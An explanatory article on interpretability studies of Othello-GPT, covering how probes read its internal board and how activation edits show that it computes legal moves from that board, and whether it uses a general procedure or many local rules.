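# What board-state interventions in Othello-GPT show about how legal moves are computed

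## Othello-GPT and the tools used to look inside it

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network that underlies modern language models. It takes a list of moves from a game of Othello and predicts the next move. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it in *Emergent World Representations* to test whether a network trained only on sequences just learns surface correlations or forms an internal model of the process that produced the sequences. Although the training data never shows the board, researchers can read the contents of all 64 squares from the network's activations. When they edit those activations to encode a different position, the predicted moves change to suit it. How the network gets from a position to its legal moves is less settled.

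### The rules of Othello

Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid. A square's name combines a row letter, A to H from the top, with a column digit, 0 to 7 from the left. Li and colleagues count columns from 1, so their C5 is C4 in this scheme. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* define a move as outflanking, which means placing a disc so that it and another disc of the same colour enclose an unbroken straight row of one or more opposing discs. The row can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and the player then flips the enclosed discs.

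The game starts with white discs on D4 and E3 and black discs on D3 and E4. Black moves first. Suppose Black plays C4. Just below it is the white disc on D4, and below that the black disc on E4, so Black has flanked D4 and turns it black. The middle of the board now looks like this, with White's legal moves marked:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | legal | black | legal |
| **D** | | black | black | |
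| **E** | | white | black | legal |
| **F** | | | | |

White can play C3 because the black disc on D3 has a white disc behind it on E3. White can also play E5, which flips E4 along the row, or C5, which flips D4 along the diagonal. If White plays C5, D4 turns white again, so it has changed colour twice in two moves without anyone placing a disc on it. Changes like this are partly why the state of an Othello board is hard to work out from a list of moves.

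A player must move if any move would outflank an opposing disc, and otherwise forfeits the turn. A move flips every row it outflanks, but the flipped discs do not cause further flips.

The rule for legal moves is simpler to state with labels that depend on whose turn it is. MINE refers to the discs of the player to move, and YOURS refers to the opponent's discs. A square is a legal move exactly when it is EMPTY and, in at least one of the eight directions, a run of one or more adjacent YOURS discs leads from it to a MINE disc. The EMPTY square, the run and the MINE disc form a line pattern. The run can be up to six discs long because no line on the board has more than eight squares.

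### The model and its training data

Li and colleagues trained two main versions of the model, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The championship set had about 140,000 games in which human experts were trying to win, with a fifth held out for validation. The synthetic set had 20 million games made of random legal moves. Nearly all later work on the model's internals uses the synthetic version, and "Othello-GPT" on its own means that version.

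Othello-GPT has 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a width of 512. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. Its vocabulary has one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares start occupied. The version that most researchers now load has an extra token for a pass. The model takes up to 59 moves as input. Each square is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the model had to learn even that C4 is next to D4.

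Inside, the network processes every move of a game in parallel. For each move it keeps a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of that move and its place in the sequence. The layers, numbered 0 to 7, add to this vector one after another. In each layer the attention heads go first, copying information from the vectors of earlier moves into the current one. Then comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of 2,048 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a curve that flattens most negative values to near zero, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

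x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the 8 heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After layer 7, a last matrix converts the vector into one raw score per square, called the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because every component only adds to the stream, a researcher can split any linear measurement of it into contributions from each head and neuron. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) use this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* to trace where information comes from.

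Because the training games are random, there is no strategy to predict, and the model's output is in effect a list of legal moves. Training rewards the model for matching the true distribution of next moves. If every legal move is equally likely, the best possible prediction gives probability 1/K to each of the K legal moves and zero to the rest, as Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. After Black's C4, for example, the best prediction gives a third each to C3, C5 and E5.

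Li and colleagues describe their games as uniform samples of the leaves of the game tree, which, taken literally, would favour moves with many continuations. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes the games as a series of uniform random choices among the legal moves, and the model's behaviour fits this description better. In the games Nanda examined, legal moves all had nearly the same log-probability, around −2 (about one in seven), while illegal moves were around −11 (about one in 60,000).

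### How often it gets the rules right

The usual measure is the top-1 error rate, which is how often the model's most probable move is illegal. In 2022 Li and colleagues reported rates of 0.01% for the synthetic model, 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they also trained a model on 20 million games from which they had removed one of Black's four opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

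Other networks also reach this low error rate. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on the same data, and every one got below 0.1% on the full synthetic set. With fewer games, the error rates were much higher. GPT-2, with no earlier training on language, had an error rate of 49.2% after 2,000 synthetic games and 10.4% after 2 million. Without language pretraining, the seven models had error rates between 3.6% and 5.7% on championship games, close to the original figure. All seven did worse than that on 200,000 synthetic games, so the championship model's higher error rate is probably due more to the small number of games than to the strategy in them.

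Top-1 error is a lenient measure because it checks only whether the model's top prediction is a legal move. It doesn't count other legal moves the model has missed, or the small probabilities on illegal squares, which add up over a game. Cao and colleagues had the model generate 1,000 complete games by sampling from its own predictions, and 885 were legal throughout, which is roughly one illegal move in 500. Garg (2026) rechecked the top-1 figure on 1,000 fresh random games in *How High Is 0.6?* and found that the top prediction was legal in 99.94% of 58,992 positions. The figure fell to 98.67% just after a forfeited turn, where the model has to infer whose turn it is because the move list does not mark forfeits.

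### Reading the board with probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and learns to predict something the researcher already knows, in this case the contents of a square. The simplest kind is linear. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a linear probe that has a matrix W_s with 3 rows and 512 columns for each square s. Multiplying W_s by the residual stream vector gives a score for each of the three possible contents, and the probe predicts the one with the highest score. Each row is a direction in the 512-dimensional space, so the whole board takes 64 × 3 = 192 directions. A nonlinear probe adds a layer of hidden units between the activations and the scores, which lets it combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

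Li and colleagues trained their probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear ones did badly, with error rates that never fell below 20%, while the nonlinear ones got down to 1.7%. They concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda and colleagues then changed the labels from black and white to MINE and YOURS, and the puzzle went away. Their accuracies, in per cent:

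| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, MINE/YOURS/EMPTY | 90.9 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The white disc on E3 shows why the labels make such a difference. Before Black plays C4, the disc is YOURS, because Black is to move. Afterwards it is MINE, although its colour hasn't changed. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and t is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, then the product m = c × t is +1 when the disc is MINE and −1 when it is YOURS. The model stores m along a direction of the residual stream. To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply m by t, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations. The direction that corresponds to "black" on one move corresponds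 to "white" on the next, so the two cancel out when the moves of a whole game are pooled.

Nanda found that a linear probe for colour worked almost perfectly when trained only on positions with Black to move, and so did one trained only on positions with White to move. The two probes were close to negatives of each other, which is direct evidence that the model codes discs as MINE or YOURS, relative to the player to move. In hindsight this coding is natural for the task, because swapping all the colours turns Black's legal moves into White's, so a single line pattern of MINE and YOURS covers both players.

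Garg compared the probes with a baseline that uses only which player placed each disc and how long ago, without working out any flips. For black/white/empty, this baseline gets 76 to 80% of squares right, depending on the classifier. Garg's linear colour probe did no better, at 74.5%, and giving a classifier the model's activations as well as the placement record did not improve its accuracy. For MINE/YOURS/EMPTY, the placement record gave about 81%, while the linear probe reached 98.6%. The relative probe therefore does pick up the effect of flips, which is the hard part of tracking an Othello board.

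High probe accuracy does not prove that the model computes the board state or uses it. The probe might instead compute the board from simpler information in the activations. This is a real concern with nonlinear probes, but Li and colleagues found that theirs were wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network, so the probe cannot be computing the board entirely by itself. A linear probe can compute even less. The activations might also contain board information that the model does not use. Probing cannot rule this out, so researchers edited the board representation and observed the output.

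Lee and colleagues studied how the 192 directions relate to one another by training a more constrained probe. It assigns one vector to each square and one to each of the three contents, then combines the two by a fixed rule. This probe matched the linear probe's 99% with a little under 58% as many parameters. The board representation therefore has a format that is shared across squares. The computation that reads it may not be shared, since later layers could still treat every corner of the board separately.

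### From moves to board, and from board to moves

Nanda points out that a readable board lets researchers separately study the components that turn the list of moves into a board and those that turn the board into predictions. Singh and colleagues also describe the model as a two-step procedure that first updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves.

How Othello-GPT works out the board is a hard question, and only parts of the answer are known. With eight layers, the model cannot replay 59 moves one after another, as a human programmer would, so it has to compute the positions after all the moves in parallel. Nanda and colleagues showed that the attention heads of layer 0 pass along which squares players have used, so a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy before the first MLP has run. Working out which discs have been flipped takes several more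 layers.

The legality computation goes from the board to the set of legal moves. A programmer would write the rule once and loop over squares, directions and run lengths. The model might use a similarly general procedure, with components that each serve many squares and directions. Or it might hold a large collection of local rules, each of which checks one or a few line patterns at fixed squares. Some of its neurons do seem to fire for particular line patterns. Either design could produce an error rate of 0.01%, so telling them apart requires changing the model's internal representation of the board, or disabling some of the parts that read it, and seeing which legal moves are affected.

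## How the board inside the model is edited, and what the edits did

To edit the board, a researcher runs the model on the moves of an ordinary game and uses a probe to decode the board B from its activations. The researcher then changes the activations until the probe decodes a different board B', which usually differs from B by one square. If the model uses its board information to find legal moves, it should now predict the legal moves of B'. Otherwise, its predictions should stay the same or become nonsensical.

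After Black opens with C4, White can reply with C3, C5 or E5. If an edit turns the disc on D3 white, D3 changes from YOURS to MINE for White, the player to move. C3 is no longer legal, because the disc below it is now White's own. The new white disc also completes three line patterns, so White can play D5 (flipping D4), F5 (flipping E4) and B5 (flipping C4). The legal moves of B' are therefore B5, C5, D5, E5 and F5. The edit changes the legality of four squares, each in a different direction from D3. No real game leads to this board, since Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white one.

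### Gradient descent on the activations

Li and colleagues made their edits with the nonlinear probe. Gradient descent normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. Here the weights of the model and the probe stay fixed, and the activations change instead. Let x be the residual stream vector for the latest move, and p_θ(x) the probe's probabilities for the contents of the target square. The cross-entropy loss L_CE is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the desired contents, so it is high as long as the probe reads the old board. Each step moves x a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

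x' = x − α · ∂L_CE(p_θ(x), B') / ∂x

α sets the step size. After enough steps, the probe outputs B' and the model continues its computation from the new vector.

Editing the vector once is not enough, because the next layer's attention heads copy in information from the vectors of earlier moves, which still match the old board. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a flipped disc was back to its old colour one layer later. They therefore repeated the edit after every layer from the middle of the network to the end, and the disc then kept its new colour.

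A single vector encodes all 64 squares, so pushing it towards a new value for one square could disturb the others. To discourage this, Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty to the loss:

L = (loss on the changed square) + β · (sum of the losses on the 63 unchanged squares)

The penalty made no clear difference to the average number of errors. As β rose from 0 to 0.9, the average varied between 0.19 and 0.77 without a trend, and with no penalty at all it was 0.22.

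### Adding a probe direction

Nanda was wary of this method, because gradient descent is powerful enough to push activations far away from anything the model normally produces. If the model really stores each square along a direction, changing the coordinate along that direction should be enough. Nanda took the unit vector u that points from YOURS to MINE for a square, measured the coordinate x·u, and replaced it with −k times its old value:

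x' = x − (1 + k)(x·u)u

With k = 1, this reverses the sign, changing MINE to YOURS with the same magnitude. The first attempt, a single edit after layer 4 with k = 1, worked. In other games Nanda had to adjust k, trying values up to 16, and in one game the edit worked well only when made after layer 3.

Nanda and colleagues later simplified the edit further. They took the linear probe's vector w for the desired contents of the square and added it to the residual stream at every layer:

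x' = x + α·w

Adding the MINE vector flips a disc from YOURS to MINE, and adding the EMPTY vector erases it. Adding α times the probe vector w to the activation x raises the probe's score for the desired contents, w·x, by α times the squared length of w. Any other score, with probe vector v, changes by α(v·w), which is zero only if v and w are perpendicular. Editing one square therefore also shifts the probe's reading of another square if their vectors are not perpendicular.

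### Counting errors

Li and colleagues tested their edits on 2,000 cases, each made up of a partial game, a target square and new contents for that square. Half of the cases used boards that legal play can reach, which they call natural, and the rest used unreachable boards. For each case they counted the N legal moves on the edited board, B', and took the N squares to which the edited model gave the highest probabilities. The error is the number of false positives (squares in the top N that are illegal on B') plus the number of false negatives (legal moves missing from the top N).

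The number of illegal squares in the top N always equals the number of legal moves missing from it. If h of the top N squares are legal, the other N − h are illegal, and since there are N legal moves in all, N − h of them are missing. The error is therefore 2(N − h), so each wrong square counts as two errors. An average error of 0.12 over 1,000 cases means 120 errors, or 60 wrong squares. At most 60 cases can contain a mistake, so the model got the full set of legal moves right in at least 94% of cases.

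The baseline is the score of the unedited model's predictions against the legal moves of B'. On the example board, its top five would be C3, C5, E5 and two squares that are illegal on the original board. C5 and E5 are still legal on B'. If neither of the two illegal squares is legal on B', the model makes six errors, with three wrong predictions and three missed legal moves. The benchmark's edits were milder and changed the status of 2.12 squares on average.

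Li and colleagues found an average of 2.68 errors without an edit on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. By the same reasoning, at most 6% of the reachable cases and 3% of the unreachable cases contained a mistake. Two other measures, the F1 score and the divergence from a uniform distribution over the legal moves, showed a similar trend.

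When an edit produces an unreachable board, the model must be computing legal moves for a position that its training could not have contained. No game leads to such a board, so the edit can't be working by changing the activations into those of another game that the model can continue.

Nanda and colleagues ran the same kind of test, again with 1,000 cases, on vector addition:

| Edit | Errors with no edit | Errors with gradient descent | Errors with vector addition | Cases with a mistake after vector addition |
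|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 | at most 5% |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 | at most 1% |
| Undo a flip from the latest move | 1.686 | – | 0.486 | at most 24% |

The two methods are about equal for flipping, since 0.10 and 0.12 differ by ten wrong squares in 1,000 cases. Vector addition did better for erasing, with 10 wrong squares against 55. A single addition matches a long optimisation, which is good evidence that the model represents the board linearly. This also answers Nanda's worry about gradient descent, at least for this model, because vector addition has far less freedom to do something strange. Vector addition also kept working in the second half of the game.

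The last row of the table reports an intervention on a different direction. Nanda and colleagues had found that a linear probe can also identify which discs the latest move flipped, a property they call FLIPPED. In each case they picked one of those discs at random, subtracted its FLIPPED direction, and scored the predictions against the board on which that disc had kept its old colour. The errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486, a reduction of 71%, compared with 96% for flipping a disc directly. The model evidently uses the FLIPPED information, but the weaker effect suggests that other information also helps determine how it finally represents a square.

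Vector addition also works on networks trained on more than one game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on two Othello variants with different rules. They edited boards by adding probe vectors at all eight layers with α = 5, and measured errors in the same way. Vectors from one game's probe edited the other game's board nearly as well as the matching vectors did. They caution that editing every layer at once has the strongest effect but may be a stronger intervention than necessary.

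### How far the probabilities move

The error count depends only on how the model ranks the squares. N comes from the true rules, so the count doesn't test how many moves the model treats as legal. A newly legal move counts as a success if it ranks above every illegal square, however small its probability.

In Nanda's individual games, the moves that an edit made legal tended to score lower than the moves that had been legal all along. Nanda rightly argues that a rise in log-probability from −11, the usual level for an illegal move, to −4 would still be a major effect, since it makes the move about a thousand times more likely. But an ordinary legal move is at about −2, so a move at −4 would pass the benchmark despite being only about a seventh as likely as an ordinary legal move.

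Nanda suggests several reasons for the shortfall. The direction came from a probe trained on layer 6, but the edit was made after layer 4. The model may compute the board state across neighbouring layers, so that some of the work is already done before the edit. The model was also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages it to store the same information in more than one place. Nanda had made little effort to tune the edits, and calls them the weakest part of the investigation.

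A more systematic measurement came three years later. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained a new model with the same design and made 1,000 edits, each flipping one disc after 20 moves. They left out any flip that did not change the legal moves. Their main score compares the predicted probabilities with the two correct answers, on just the squares whose legality changes:

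Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

Here d_old is the distance from the prediction to the correct probabilities for B, and d_new is the distance to those for B'. The index runs from −1, a perfect match with the old board, to +1, a perfect match with the new one. Unedited predictions scored −0.93. Linear edits raised this to +0.82 and gradient descent to +0.83, which corresponds to a prediction about ten times closer to the new board than to the old. On a second score, which covers the whole output, linear edits removed 70% of the error and gradient descent 72%. The probabilities therefore move most of the way, and this larger sample supports Nanda's impression that they stop somewhat short.

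The linear edit in this experiment refines vector addition. It computes the smallest change to the vector that makes the linear probe's output match the whole desired board, which accounts for the overlap between squares, and applies that change only once. Brodjian and colleagues also tried a third method, the inverse map, in which a small network learns to produce a residual stream vector from a board. The edit replaces the model's own vector with this network's output.

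### Editing two discs, or the whole board

If the model reads its board one square at a time, it should be possible to change several squares at once. Nanda tried this in one game by flipping the neighbouring discs F5 and F6, which should have made G6 illegal. The model's prediction for G6 fell, but the effect was weaker and more fragile than for single flips.

Larger samples are more encouraging. Brodjian and colleagues flipped one black and one white disc together in 2,000 cases, and used an exhaustive search over games to establish which of the edited boards legal play could reach. The Edit Index for each method:

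| Method | One disc, reachable | One disc, unreachable | Two discs, reachable | Two discs, unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit | +0.79 | +0.84 | +0.74 | +0.72 |
| Gradient descent | +0.84 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.76 |
| Inverse map | +0.83 | +0.79 | +0.78 | +0.76 |

Every method does slightly worse when two discs are flipped, by up to 0.12 for the linear edit on unreachable boards, but none fails. Whether legal play can reach the board makes almost no difference, which agrees with Li and colleagues' result. Nanda's double edit may have been weaker because the scaling was crude or because the two discs were neighbours. The table doesn't sort the pairs by distance, so it can't show which explanation is right.

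Editing one square may also change neighbouring squares. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained another copy of the model on 5 million games and found that the probe directions of adjacent squares overlap. When Baldwin flipped the corner disc A0, which should not have affected any legal move, the probe showed that the diagonally adjacent disc on B1 had flipped too. The model then gave a low probability to B3, which was legal on the board Baldwin intended but not on the board the edit had actually produced. It isn't clear whether the overlap lies in the model itself or the probe has picked up a correlation between the two squares. Either way, some of the errors in the benchmarks may come from imprecise edits rather than from the model misreading its board.

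Baldwin describes other single-layer edits as near perfect. After one edit flips two discs of opposite colours at once, the model drops the moves that should become illegal and gives the new legal moves the same probability as the old ones. Another edit puts a disc on an empty square that nobody has played, which could never have occurred in training. These are worked examples, and Baldwin gives no average error for edits of one or two discs to compare with 0.12 or 0.10.

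In his systematic tests, Baldwin used a more drastic edit that replaced the entire board. He used an approximate inverse of the linear probe's matrix to turn a desired set of scores for the squares into a vector, then overwrote the residual stream with that vector. This erased whatever else the model had stored there for the current move. Baldwin did this about 28,000 times, each time giving the model one game's moves and another game's board, and measured how much probability the model gave to moves that were illegal on the new board. The edit worked best after layers 3 and 4. In the example Baldwin shows, the probabilities were imperfect but clearly separated legal moves from illegal ones, even though the later attention heads kept bringing in information from the original game.

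The inverse map of Brodjian and colleagues makes the same kind of replacement, using a vector computed for the target board. As a control, they instead wrote in the average of the model's vectors for the ten most similar boards in their data. This failed, with an Edit Index of −0.09 and predictions that were less accurate overall than with no edit. Since a roughly correct board is not enough, the later layers must depend on the contents of specific squares.

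### Latent saliency maps

Edits can also show which squares a particular prediction depends on. Li and colleagues chose a move that the model predicts, recorded its probability p₀, and then edited each square s in turn, recording the new probability p_s each time. The saliency of the square is the drop:

S_s = p₀ − p_s

Colouring the board by these values gives what they call a latent saliency map.

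For the synthetic model, the highest values fell on exactly the squares that make the move legal, and nearly everything else was low. Where a move flips a run of several discs, only the first disc of the run stood out. The map is correct, although a human player would probably mark the whole line. Suppose a line consists of the EMPTY square, two YOURS discs and a MINE disc. If the first YOURS disc becomes MINE, the empty square has no opposing disc next to it on that line, so the line no longer makes the move legal. If the second one becomes MINE, the run is one disc shorter and the move is still legal.

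The maps are less informative when a move flips discs along two lines, because breaking one line leaves the move legal, so no single edit removes the prediction. Li and colleagues describe the rule as an AND within each line and an OR across the eight lines, and note that their maps show only the AND. They left open how to recover the OR.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, made similar maps with linear edits and included currently illegal moves. A move's logit rose after edits that should make it legal and fell after edits that should make it illegal. The model therefore uses the board both to add moves and to remove them.

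The results differed for the championship model, which was trained on games between experts. The squares that determine legality usually had high saliency, but so did many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to the task, since predicting an expert's move takes more than knowing which moves are legal, and good moves depend on features of the whole board. That is plausible, but probe error may be another cause. The nonlinear probe's lowest error rate was 9.4% of squares in the championship model, compared with 1.7% in the synthetic one. Edits based on a less accurate probe are likely to be less precise, so some of the extra saliency could come from squares that the edit changed by accident.

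### Evidence that the model uses its board

Probing had shown that board information was present in Othello-GPT, but not whether the model used it. The edits show that it does. The probes were trained only on what stands on each square, and the edits made no use of legal moves either. So when the predictions change to the legal moves of B', the model's later layers must have computed them from the edited board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), which examines claims about what such models understand, also concludes that the experiments support a board representation with a demonstrated role in prediction.

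The added vector probably changes the model's predictions through its computation on the board, rather than by directly raising or lowering the scores of certain moves. The vector for a given square is the same in every game, but its correct effect depends on the other discs. In the example above, turning D3 to MINE makes B5 legal only because there is a YOURS disc on C4. Li and colleagues also found that when they edited only the deepest layers, the probe read the new board but the model had too little computation left to adapt its predictions. A vector that changed the scores directly would not need that computation.

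The test can also fail, which makes its success more meaningful. Brodjian and colleagues trained a model on a variant of Othello in which discs never flip. Each square therefore always receives the same colour, so the model gains nothing by tracking colours separately. A linear probe read the board perfectly from the model's activations, as it did even with an untrained network. But the edits had no effect, with an Edit Index of −0.95 for the linear edit and −0.97 for gradient descent, so they gave no evidence that the model used this board information.

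A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, though. In another variant without flips, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own, so legal moves do depend on colour. The linear probe was slightly more accurate than on standard Othello, but the linear edit reached only −0.23 and the gradient-descent edit −0.96. An inverse map fitted to positions at a single point in the game reached +0.86 on the same model. So the model could respond to an edited board, but the probes had not supplied directions that controlled it.

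## Why a successful edit fits both a general procedure and many local rules

The edits show that Othello-GPT works out its legal moves from its internal board, but they don't show how, because very different mechanisms can produce the same legal moves. Chawla and colleagues define a game by a starting board, an update rule that turns a board and a move into the next board, and a validation rule V that assigns each board its set of legal moves. V doesn't specify how to compute those moves. An edit experiment changes the model's internal board and tests only whether the model's predicted moves match the ones V assigns to the new board.

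### Counting the line patterns

A square is a legal move if at least one line pattern starts there. Write s + kd for the square k steps from s in direction d. Then:

legal(s) = OR over d and n of [ EMPTY(s) AND YOURS(s+d) AND … AND YOURS(s+nd) AND MINE(s+(n+1)d) ]

Here d ranges over the eight directions and n, the number of flanked discs, ranges from 1 to 6, excluding combinations that extend past the edge of the board. Each bracket describes one line pattern as an AND of conditions on fixed squares.

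The number of possible brackets follows from the board's geometry. A bracket that flanks n discs covers n + 2 squares, so it fits into a row or column of eight in 7 − n places. There are eight rows and eight columns, and the EMPTY square can be at either end, which gives 32(7 − n) brackets. A diagonal bracket spans a square block n + 2 wide, which fits on the board in (7 − n)² places. Each block has two diagonals, and the EMPTY square can be at either end of each, which adds 4(7 − n)² brackets.

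| Discs flanked (n) | Rows and columns | Diagonals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 144 | 336 |
| 2 | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| 3 | 128 | 64 | 192 |
| 4 | 96 | 36 | 132 |
| 5 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| All | 672 | 364 | 1,036 |

Players never move to the four centre squares. Each of these is the EMPTY square of 19 patterns, and removing those 76 patterns from the list leaves 960. The other 60 squares have between 15 and 18 patterns each, and the corners have the most.

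This is a short list for a network of this size, because a single neuron can check a whole pattern. Suppose that each condition contributes 1 to the neuron's input if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and that the neuron subtracts n + 1 from the sum:

z = EMPTY(s) + YOURS(s+d) + … + MINE(s+(n+1)d) − (n+1)

When all n + 2 conditions hold, z is 1. If any condition fails, z is zero or negative and the neuron outputs almost nothing. So 960 neurons, less than half of one layer's 2,048, could implement a complete set of local rules, each raising the logit of its own square. The neurons' contributions add up, so a move that flips discs along three lines would have its logit raised three times as much as a move that flips discs along one. The best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, so a later component would have to even out this difference.

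### The same moves by another route

A programmer would probably not write out 960 rules. A shorter way is to define when a YOURS disc is flanked in some direction:

flanked_d(s) = YOURS(s) AND [ MINE(s+d) OR flanked_d(s+d) ]

legal(s) = EMPTY(s) AND [ flanked_d(s+d) for at least one d ]

The first line refers to itself, so the program steps along the run until it reaches something other than a YOURS disc. These two lines are a general procedure because they cover every square, direction and run length, and no particular square appears in them.

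Expanding the self-reference gives back the long OR of ANDs, so the procedure and the complete list agree on every possible arrangement of the 64 squares, about 3.4 × 10³⁰. If a researcher edits the board from B to B', both give the legal moves of B'. A perfect score is therefore equally likely under either mechanism, and someone who began with even odds between them should still have even odds after any number of edits. The low error counts in the editing experiments are good evidence that the model computes something close to V from its board, but they are not evidence about which of these two mechanisms it uses.

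Take the diagonal that runs down and to the right from C0, and suppose that no other line makes C0 legal:

| | C0 | D1 | E2 | F3 | Pattern that makes C0 legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | EMPTY | YOURS | MINE | MINE | C0, D1, E2 |
| After the edit | EMPTY | YOURS | YOURS | MINE | C0, D1, E2, F3 |

The edit changes E2 from MINE to YOURS. C0 is legal both before and after the edit, but through different patterns. In a network of local rules, the neuron for the three-square pattern turns off and the neuron for the four-square pattern turns on. In the general procedure, D1 counts as flanked both times, but the procedure takes one more step after the edit. The two networks' internal computations would differ, but both networks predict C0 before and after.

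The Edit Index that Brodjian and colleagues use would not capture this case, because it covers only squares whose legality changes, and the legality of C0 does not change. The saliency maps of Li and colleagues involve the same switch in reverse, from a longer pattern to a shorter one. A general procedure would produce the same map as a complete list of local rules.

### Why unreachable boards are a weak test

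Editing also works on boards that no legal game can reach. This is evidence against memorised positions, but much weaker evidence against local rules, because a local rule depends only on the squares on its own line and can work however unusual the rest of the board is.

In the earlier example, Black opens at C4 and an edit turns the disc on D3 white. The edited board is unreachable because it has the wrong number of discs of each colour, but those counts don't affect which moves are legal. The new moves at B5, D5 and F5 each depend on an empty square, one black disc and the white disc on D3, which is an ordinary arrangement near the middle of the board. The training games include more than a billion positions, so they must contain each of these three patterns many times. A model that had learned only local rules from those games would handle the edited board without difficulty.

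A harder test would use a board on which a move depends on a line pattern that never came up in training. Brodjian and colleagues' variant with normal placement and no flips comes close, because changing a disc's colour there creates a combination absent from training. Every kind of edit fails in this variant. They explain the failure using a causal state, the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full history does. Each square always gets the same colour in this variant, so the summary can omit colour, and the data has no examples of how the rules treat a disc of the other colour. The failure is therefore evidence about the board representation but not about how the model would process an unfamiliar line, because the edit never produced such a line for the model to process.

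Edits don't always work as well on unreachable boards as on reachable ones. In the variant where players may place a disc next to any of their own and nothing flips, Brodjian and colleagues changed two discs at once with their inverse map. On reachable boards, the Edit Index was +0.88 and the edit removed 78% of the error over the whole output. On unreachable boards, the index was +0.65, but the edit removed only 8% of the overall error, so it had disturbed much of the rest of the prediction. Standard Othello shows no such gap. The gap is evidence about how flexibly the model can represent boards, but it is consistent with the model using either a general procedure or many local rules to compute legal moves from them.

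### When the rules are incomplete or approximate

The argument so far assumes that both mechanisms are perfect, but Garg found that the model's top prediction is occasionally illegal. Brodjian and colleagues used a more sensitive measure, the gap between their model's average loss and the lowest average loss any predictor could achieve. The gap was 0.018 nats per move, so the model typically gave the next move about 98% of the ideal probability.

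The model could make errors like these because it has the wrong board or because it works out the wrong legal moves from a correct one. In the variant with normal placement and no flips, the gap was only 0.001 nats. Both games have the same rule for legal moves, so most of the gap in standard Othello probably comes from keeping track of flips. The comparison is imperfect, though, because with fixed colours the model can find the legal moves from the occupied squares alone.

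An incomplete list of local rules and a faulty general procedure should cause errors in different places. If the model had no rule for the four-square pattern from C0 to F3, changing E2 to YOURS would wrongly remove C0 from its predictions, but the model could still handle the same arrangement correctly elsewhere on the board. A fault in a component that handles all the lines in one direction would cause errors at many squares. Edits can therefore distinguish the two accounts if the researcher records which pattern each error involves.

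An average over random edits would mostly hide missing rules. A model that lacked every pattern with five or six flanked discs would be missing 116 of the 960 rules, or 12%. But runs that long are probably uncommon in random games, and a square at the end of one may be legal along another line anyway, so the model could still have a low average error on 1,000 randomly chosen edits.

### Whether a parallel network can have a general procedure

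One reasonable objection to asking whether Othello-GPT uses a general procedure or many local rules is that a network might contain a perfectly general procedure and still look like a list of rules. When an ordinary processor runs the programmer's version, with its loops over squares, directions and run lengths, it carries out a long series of small checks, each on a few particular squares. Without the source code, the only trace of the loops is the order of the checks. On hardware that performs all the checks at once, as a transformer does, even the order is gone, and the computation looks like a collection of unrelated local rules.

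Addition, like the Othello rule, can be computed with many local checks. At school, people learn to add from right to left, carrying a digit when necessary. A fast circuit for binary addition works out each carry directly, without waiting for the carries before it. There is a carry into a position if some lower position generates one and every position in between passes it on. This condition is an OR of ANDs with the same form as the Othello rule. The MINE disc corresponds to the position that generates the carry, and the YOURS discs to the positions that pass it on. Each gate in the circuit does only a trivial local check, but most people would still say that the circuit as a whole adds.

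Othello-GPT's architecture may also favor many local rules. The step-by-step version of the procedure needs up to six steps for the longest runs, and the model has only eight layers for everything, including working out the board. Sharing a rule between squares is also difficult in a transformer. An image-recognition network can apply the same check everywhere by sliding one small set of weights over a picture. Othello-GPT reuses its weights across the moves of a game, but it holds all 64 squares of the current board in a single vector, with separate directions for each square. A check for "EMPTY, then YOURS, then MINE, going down and right" would therefore need a separate copy for each place where the pattern can occur. A rule in terms of relative positions, plus the machinery to apply it everywhere, might not use less of the model's capacity than one rule for each absolute position.

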